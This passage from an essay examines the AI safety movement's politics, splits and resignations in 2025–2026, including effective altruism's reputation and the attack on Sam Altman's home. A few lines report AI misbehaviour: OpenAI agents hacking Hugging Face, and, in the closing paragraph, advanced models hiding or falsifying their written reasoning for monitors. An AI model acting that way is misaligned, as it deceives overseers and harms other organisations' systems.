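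Some of these concerns conflict with the founding movement's. One principle holds that AI systems must never receive legal personhood, and that nobody should design them so that they deserve it. Some effective altruists take the welfare of AI systems seriously and might want to leave their legal status open, though Effective Altruism Estonia is among the signers. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of the "animating vision" but noted that some of the liability provisions needed more work.

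An ally may also want only a small part of a movement's programme. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, on protecting families from chatbots. The tasks were training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners.

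Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" on 15 September 2026. Both attacked the power of technology companies, but they proposed conflicting remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the most advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether before turning to rules at home. A treaty would require negotiating with the government that Bannon wants to isolate.

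In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent agreed with the institute that superintelligence should be prohibited until developers proved it safe. But the institute paid for the poll and had people choose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that tends to produce large majorities for whichever statement sounds more cautious. The poll shows that people readily agree with the position, but it is much weaker evidence that the issue would affect how they vote.

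### Opponents find the old name again

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology dangerous and "pretty dystopian" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism that push for regulation.

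The new names gave little protection. Scribner identified Coefficient Giving in a few words as the former Open Philanthropy and recalled its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks political donors, also lists it with its old name. The organisation had never tried to hide its past, but a movement that hopes a new name will end an argument can expect others to bring up the old one.

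Effective altruism's membership makes it easy for opponents to present worry about AI as the hobby of a small and privileged group. In a 2024 survey, 70 percent of members leaned left, about 69 percent were men and 75 percent were white, and their average age was 32. The left makes a similar criticism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. In November Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, called for "humanists" to take the lead instead. Calling the cause "pro-human" can answer either criticism, but only if the people and the sources of money change too.

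So far the attacks seem to have hurt AI safety more with officials than with the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that these fears grew after the attacks began. A single poll can't show that fears grew, but this one does show that they were still common despite the attacks. This fits the British surveys in which the public had little against effective altruism.

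Leicht reported in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that senior members of Trump's administration were watching where AI safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. For those officials the connection did disqualify a group, much as it did for the judge in Dover, but the reason was their politics, and a different administration might not care.

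### One party or two

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* applies Jeffrey Heninger's history of how environmentalism became partisan to AI safety. His main advice is to make allies in both parties, among congressional staff and think tanks as well as politicians. He also advises campaigners to keep trying once one party starts to turn away, to avoid taking positions on unrelated issues, and to work on local problems, because local politics is less divided by party. He warns against proposing badly designed bills and losing, since the energy tax of 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol gave opponents something to rally against. Heninger acknowledges that these lessons rest mostly on one movement. He compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s, when most people had not yet made up their minds.

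The federal record supports him. Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the movement's largest success in Washington, and Trump revoked it by signing an order of his own. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites this as an example of how fragile the gains from working quietly with officials have been.

The movement's allies did better when they came from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht gives much of the credit to Bannon and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who convinced their colleagues that ordinary voters opposed the ban. If the ban had passed, California's and New York's laws might have had no effect. The ban's opponents were motivated more by children's safety, jobs and states' rights than by the risk of extinction, so the coalition was broad partly because its members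 had different reasons for joining it.

The state laws fit less well. All three states had Democratic governors, yet Democrats' opposition defeated SB 1047. The defeat did little lasting harm, since a weaker bill passed a year later. California's Democrats controlled the state throughout, so no rival party could build a campaign around the defeat as Republicans did after the energy tax. Heninger's warning about losing probably applies mainly where two parties compete.

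Trump's attacks tie AI safety to the left, while the AI industry faces opposition in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's political spending groups had changed tactics after a "bipartisan backlash". *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) found that the safety side was also spending heavily. Election spending makes enemies of the candidates it helps defeat, and a movement that wants friends in both parties has to support candidates from both.

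Heninger wants AI safety to attract people who are culturally very unlike its present members and still avoid mission creep, in which a movement takes on its allies' goals. The Pro-Human Declaration shows how hard it is to do both, since its drafters reached unions and churches by adding those groups' concerns to the text.

### A mass movement or a few experts

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the AI safety movement should not try to become a popular one. He claims that most people who want AI regulated are not mainly worried about losing control of it, so a popular movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Those fears are much easier to campaign on and could take over the movement.

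He also thinks a popular movement for AI safety would be hard to keep on course, because its policies have to change as the technology does. A movement formed to limit models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would soon have been defending a rule that no longer made sense, and supporters often treat a change in demands as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling.

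Leicht also objects that shared funding could damage credibility. Politicians took the opposition to the federal ban seriously because it looked spontaneous. If they learn that the same donors are paying for protests and for policy research, they may discount both. He accepts the research on radical flanks, but points out that moderates benefit only when the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is difficult when they share funders. He recommends narrow groups that represent particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

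Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, takes the opposite view, arguing that experts have tried and failed to influence policy behind closed doors, and that industry lobbyists and populists have filled the space they left. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls the experts' caution a sort of "anti-politics". He thinks Congress will legislate anyway, and that the constituencies that turn up will decide what the law contains.

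Leicht's worry that extinction will drop off the agenda has less force if the public was never much concerned about it. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer concludes that existential risk may have to join other causes to get into a bill at all. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the general public, is still most concerned about extinction but thinks that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

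Later events have not settled the argument, but they count against part of each case. Officials tried to discredit the public's fears by pointing to effective altruism, as Leicht expected, but the fears persisted. He was also right that allies would fill the agenda with other issues, but superintelligence stayed on it. The declaration kept its demand for a prohibition, and in September 2026 Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, with the support of Greg Casar, who leads the House Progressive Caucus.

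Transformer's argument has a different weakness. In an earlier Transformer article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab explained that the climate movement can include very different groups because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing warming. She doubted that striking screenwriters, people fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence share such a goal. "Human control" is now the obvious candidate, but the phrase can mean a union's veto over automation or a treaty with China.

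Neither side can claim that its strategy produced the alarm of 2026. Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were themselves warning the public that September. A movement's choice of words could hardly have caused those warnings, and a quieter or louder campaign probably would not have prevented them.

### Lessons from cage-free eggs

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has drawn a lesson from campaigns for farm animals. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he recalled that when Open Philanthropy took up animal welfare, many advocates were protesting with fake blood, handing out vegan leaflets and hoping eventually to ban factory farming. Lewis Bollard, hired to run the programme, wanted to press companies instead. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge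 to buy only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough, and once a few companies agreed, the rest followed quickly. Karnofsky thinks companies have kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more, and he considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

The cage-free campaign worked, he says, because the change was cheap for companies and still helped the animals a lot. He wants people to look for AI safety measures that are also cheap and effective, so that adopting them would not make a company lose the race. Somebody has to invent these measures first, just as advocates had to work out a cage-free standard before asking anyone to adopt it. He says campaigners must also accept that the aim is to improve the situation, not to solve the whole problem.

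The record fits Karnofsky's model quite well. Companies accepted published safety frameworks and incident reports, which demanded little of them, and Illinois could then ask for audits. The Paris Call's promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the same kind of commitment. But Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of what companies can manage, because he works for one and is married to its president, as he acknowledges.

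The comparison with eggs is also limited because a single careless AI company might cause a disaster that the others' care does not prevent. If half of the companies keep their cage-free promises, roughly half of the hens covered by those promises are still better off. Karnofsky partly disagrees, since he thinks responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and resist dangerous ones. But he also thinks that reducing the risk to a low level will take government policy, because everyone would have to follow the same rules.

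## 2023 to 2026: whether AI safety holds together

Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where he looks for cheap safety measures. Others who share his fear of an AI disaster think nobody who puts safety first should work there. In 2026 this disagreement led to resignations and open letters. That April, police also arrested a man they accused of attacking a chief executive's home. He had written about his fear of extinction from AI.

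### What earlier splits suggest

When part of a movement starts working with institutions, the people who want more tend to leave. Dave Foreman gave up lobbying for the Wilderness Society and helped found Earth First!, and Bruce Perens left the Open Source Initiative a year after helping to launch its name. But Margaret Sanger went on raising money for Planned Parenthood, and nobody seems to have left the animal movement over the Good Food Institute. Movements may split when the two sides want different things from the same people. Stallman wanted programmers to refuse closed software that other programmers were happy to use, whereas the Good Food Institute needed food scientists, whom animal campaigners were not trying to recruit. By that reasoning, AI safety is likely to split, because companies, campaigners and independent testers all want the same researchers.

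The precedents also suggest, more weakly, that the founding movement will lose people and money. The Free Software Foundation survived but stayed small, while the Linux Foundation's income grew to hundreds of times the Free Software Foundation's. Mercy For Animals paid to start the group that left out its moral argument.

Cooperation should last where the sides still share something concrete. Free software and open source developers used the same code and licences, so their organisations could appeal to regulators together thirteen years after the name changed. Their definitions diverged on AI models, where they could not agree on what a developer had to share. By contrast, the national environmental groups issued joint press releases but still split over NAFTA.

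### What AI safety people share

Published research is the closest thing AI safety has to shared code, since anyone can reuse a method for testing a model. The skills this work requires are useful both inside and outside companies. Benton (2026) wrote in September, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. METR had just investigated an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

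Some donors have funded both sides. According to Fortune (2025), LawZero, a non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI away from commercial pressure, had raised $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded OpenAI in 2017.

Both sides fear the same outcome. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) described speaking to the United Nations Security Council about recent AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke, and Bengio found their speeches "very similar to mine".

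A researcher who leaves Anthropic loses access to its models, whereas a programmer who disliked the direction of an open source project could copy its code and carry on elsewhere, as Amazon did with Elastic's search software. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than outsiders. An AI researcher gives up much more by leaving than Perens did, so even frightened people have a reason to stay.

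They also make different demands. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a temporary halt to developing the most advanced AI. Benton thinks even holding progress at today's pace could be a win. Others want companies to publish more or submit to outside tests.

There may also have been no single movement to divide. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, a member of Social Change Lab argued that AI had provoked only scattered resistance. Hollywood writers and actors had gone on strike, Google employees had protested against a military project, and activists had taken up the case of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Each campaign addressed a particular harm. According to the article, a movement needs shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political opening.

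The hacking incidents of 2026 come much closer to such an event than anything before the article appeared. But the people who quarrelled that year were mostly a narrower group of researchers and campaigners who already feared losing control of AI and had known one another's arguments for years.

### Holly Elmore leaves effective altruism

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, had worked at Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that later tested names for AI safety. By her own account, she was an influential effective altruist. She has written that leaving effective altruism was the last thing she wanted, but that she had to leave to campaign for a pause.

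Elmore had wanted effective altruism to mean working out the best way to improve the world and then doing it, which anyone could do in part. She thinks she lost that argument around 2017, when the movement's central organisation began concentrating on a small core of committed people and steering them into a few careers, including technical AI safety. In her view, a small group now decides what effective altruism means, because it controls the money and writes the teaching materials.

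She also says that Open Philanthropy decided what research Rethink Priorities did and whether anyone could share it, and that wanting to please the funder affected how clearly she could think. This is one former employee's account. Private commissions make up a large share of Rethink Priorities' work, which fits her account but doesn't show that a funder controlled the conclusions.

Her sharpest criticism is about the name. When she criticises effective altruists, many reply that she is not describing them. She answers that people who accept the benefits of a label must also accept responsibility for what the group does, and that anyone who has to keep explaining that they are different could stop using the label. One member replied that they called themselves an effective altruist because they wanted to find the best way to help others, and had been impressed by the people they met in global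 development. The member suspected that they had never been as deeply involved as she had.

Elmore's departure differs from the pattern of 1998, when Stallman kept both the old name and the stricter demand. Elmore gave up the old name to press a stricter demand, which was fairly new. AI safety had been mainly a research field whose leaders preferred to talk to officials and executives in private, so a public campaign for a pause broke with the field's habits as much as working for an AI company did.

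Some of the field's longest-standing members have since moved closer to her position. In March 2026 Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. So did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which for decades had treated persuading the public as a distraction. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and described the demands as hedged. One was that chief executives should commit to pausing if everyone else did too.

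### Moderates and radicals

People in AI safety often argue about whether to work as a moderate or a radical. A moderate usually means someone who cooperates with AI companies or seeks small changes in government policy. A radical wants to impose large changes, normally by winning over the public.

One defence of the moderate approach is that it keeps people thinking clearly. Someone who wants a company to adopt a cheap safety measure has to persuade engineers who know the subject well enough to notice a bad argument. A campaigner speaking to a mass audience faces less informed objections and can stay wrong for longer. For small, cheap changes, asking the company directly or starting a non-profit to do the work is also usually quicker than rousing the public.

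A critic of this defence distinguished moderate policies from moderate habits of mind. Someone could give money to PauseAI, or join one of its protests, and still care whether well-informed supporters of Anthropic thought them reasonable. The critic also doubted that large changes need a mass audience, because persuading Anthropic's leaders that their strategy is mistaken might do more for a pause than persuading voters. The defender conceded that they had treated being a moderate as nearly the same thing as working with people at AI companies.

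Elmore and the moderates each think that the other's position distorts people's judgement, and they use this to defend opposite strategies. Bengio supports Elmore from his own experience, writing that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. Both claims can be true, because arguing with experts is a good way to find a technical mistake but may be a poor way to find out that the experts should stop their work, especially for someone whose salary depends on them.

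The experiments on radical flanks don't settle which strategy works better. In those experiments, radical aims without violence did little to help moderates, so PauseAI, which uses peaceful tactics, probably does little to make AI safety's moderates look reasonable.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to The Next Web (2026), he faced charges including attempted murder and arson, and had been writing since January about his fear that AI would cause human extinction.

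Safety groups quickly condemned the attack in similar terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), issued the same day, Anthony Aguirre called it "a despicable and utterly indefensible act". PauseAI also had to explain its connection to the suspect, whom online commentators were calling a "PauseAI activist". In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group condemned all violence, harassment and intimidation, and disclosed that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It told reporters that none contained an explicit call to violence and that it had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). A moderator had once warned him that advocating violence was grounds for removal, and PauseAI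 banned him after the attack.

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that the attack had also drawn attention to Stop AI, a separate group with a similar name. Both groups said the suspect had never been a member. The moderates in the experiments gained only because readers could tell them apart from the violent group. After this attack, though, commentators linked the suspect to a peaceful organisation within days, so the safety groups had a practical as well as a moral reason to condemn him.

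Similarly, the Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run public engagement. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he called burning down the companies' labs the right response to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the labs down. He continued campaigning with his own organisations.

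People outside the field were less united. Transformer quoted social media users who joked about the attack or asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. It suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn their fear into politics. This is hard to conclude from one man, especially one who had spent two years on the server of an organised, peaceful campaign. Transformer's comparison with climate change also weakens its argument, since decades of alarming messages about the climate have not produced similar violence against oil executives.

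### People who resigned and people who stayed

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not on a safety team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported his criticisms of both companies. He said that OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic staff, he said, understood the risk but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

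Researchers, mostly from OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings before. This time two senior people at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with superintelligence. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

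| Person | Work | View of the danger | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Training research at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Resigned in September |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic's safety team | "Humanity may not survive this transition" | Left in August, to join METR |
| David Robinson | Safety reports at OpenAI | Companies are not "nearly careful enough" | Resigned by early October |
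| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Stayed |
| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | The more senior the employee, the more concerned | Stayed |

Fear did not determine who left. Benton defended the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, and wrote that many colleagues were "terrified". He said they felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

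Benton's own proposals were moderate. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems were improving, report incidents and near-misses, and let outsiders check their safety frameworks against minimum standards. He thought slowing down was technically feasible but companies lacked legal protection, since an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

Robinson was less confident that rules would help. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule, and thought it rushed from one launch to the next with too little care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but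 that the resulting failures were becoming more dangerous as the technology improved. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The new state laws depend heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. Robinson had written such documents, so his doubts are a serious problem for the movement's main legislative achievement.

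On 8 October Bengio wrote to the researchers he had trained, and to those who had trained on his work, asking them to follow. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, but argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with their companies' wish to ship the next model. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because the others would be worse. He wrote that LawZero needed people, and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

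Cooperation continued after the letter. Within a week, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had joined 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches publicly, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Benton wanted more disclosure too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. People who disagree about where to work can still ask for the same reporting rules, much as Stallman's foundation and the Open Source Initiative could oppose the same patent sale.

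### A founding movement that converts itself

Effective altruists say their community is moving towards AI very fast. One describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify with effective altruism and now say only that they work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main purpose had been comparing causes, has made AI its strategic focus. Some local and university groups have taken neutral names or turned into AI safety programmes, and a few now use the label "AI Security".

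The member who wrote about the tidal wave accepts that a niche ideology can make alliances needlessly difficult, and doesn't expect everyone to mention it. But the member objects to disparaging effective altruism, because well-informed people will connect it with AI safety anyway and think worse of both. The member worries more that groups which play down their aims to gain influence will never return to them, and cites an introductory AI safety course from BlueDot, whose reading covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the risk of catastrophe. Several times, the member met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction.

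Stallman made almost the same complaint about programmers who joined after 1998 and knew only the practical case for open source. A few conversations can't show how common the problem is, and the member did not think it had reached a crisis. Another effective altruist suggested three ways it could happen. A group might keep gathering influence and never decide it was time to use it. Its values might shift a little with each compromise or each new employee. Or its members might chase status, which they once earned by working on extinction risk but would now earn from people who care about other things. The same writer did not think staying small was the answer.

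Others see no real separation between effective altruism and AI safety. A speaker at an effective altruism conference in Boston told their history as a single story, in which both began as a way of thinking, then raised money and founded organisations, and now affect whole countries. The speaker warned that movements with this much influence can do harm, and blamed environmentalism for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. AI safety, the speaker thought, might do comparable harm through badly designed regulation or by concentrating power over AI. The speaker advised against trying to prevent this by pressing everyone towards exactly the right goals and excluding anyone who might pull the movement off course, because that might work in a start-up but not in a movement of this size.

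The prediction that a founding movement loses people is therefore only half right for AI safety. Free software lost potential recruits to a rival organisation with a rival argument, whereas effective altruism's own organisations have been changing into AI safety organisations, and their staff have often stayed. Effective altruism's other causes have probably lost attention, but it is less clear that they have lost funding. Coefficient Giving still funds work on lead poisoning, and Elmore thinks Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving, has recently regained its confidence.

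### A division that needs no label

A simpler explanation of the quarrels is that people in AI safety disagree about whether working inside an AI company makes disaster less likely, and would disagree whatever they called themselves.

The label does sort people badly. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Elmore do not identify as effective altruists, yet the Amodeis run an AI company and Elmore protests outside it. Coxon, Benton, Robinson and Bengio gave reasons that had to do with competition, culture and incentives. Bengio helped invent the technology, and changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT how far it had advanced.

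The AI companies' origins also set AI safety apart from the earlier movements. Environmental groups had to win over Du Pont and Raymond had to win over IBM, but fear of dangerous AI helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic had early links to effective altruism. A new name could hardly have prevented an argument about these origins. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, told a survey of AI safety experts that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

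This explanation accounts for the resignations better than relabeling does, but it is less convincing about effective altruism. How organisers describe a course on AI partly determines whether newcomers learn that it began with a fear of extinction. Elmore's complaint is partly about what people who share a name have to answer for. The two explanations also overlap, because groups drop old names largely to become acceptable to companies and governments, and people who distrust the companies will distrust the new names too.

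By late November the disagreement had also spread within the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described a debate at both companies about whether to keep releasing their strongest models, or even to keep training new ones. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop entirely, which is more than PauseAI asks for. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how many agree. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost.

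One proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also reduce what the two sides of AI safety have in common. Researchers already rely less on reading a model's written reasoning because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If outsiders also lost access to the models, they could reproduce little of what company researchers found. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but Benton expects that AI agents smarter than any living person could arrive within a couple of years.
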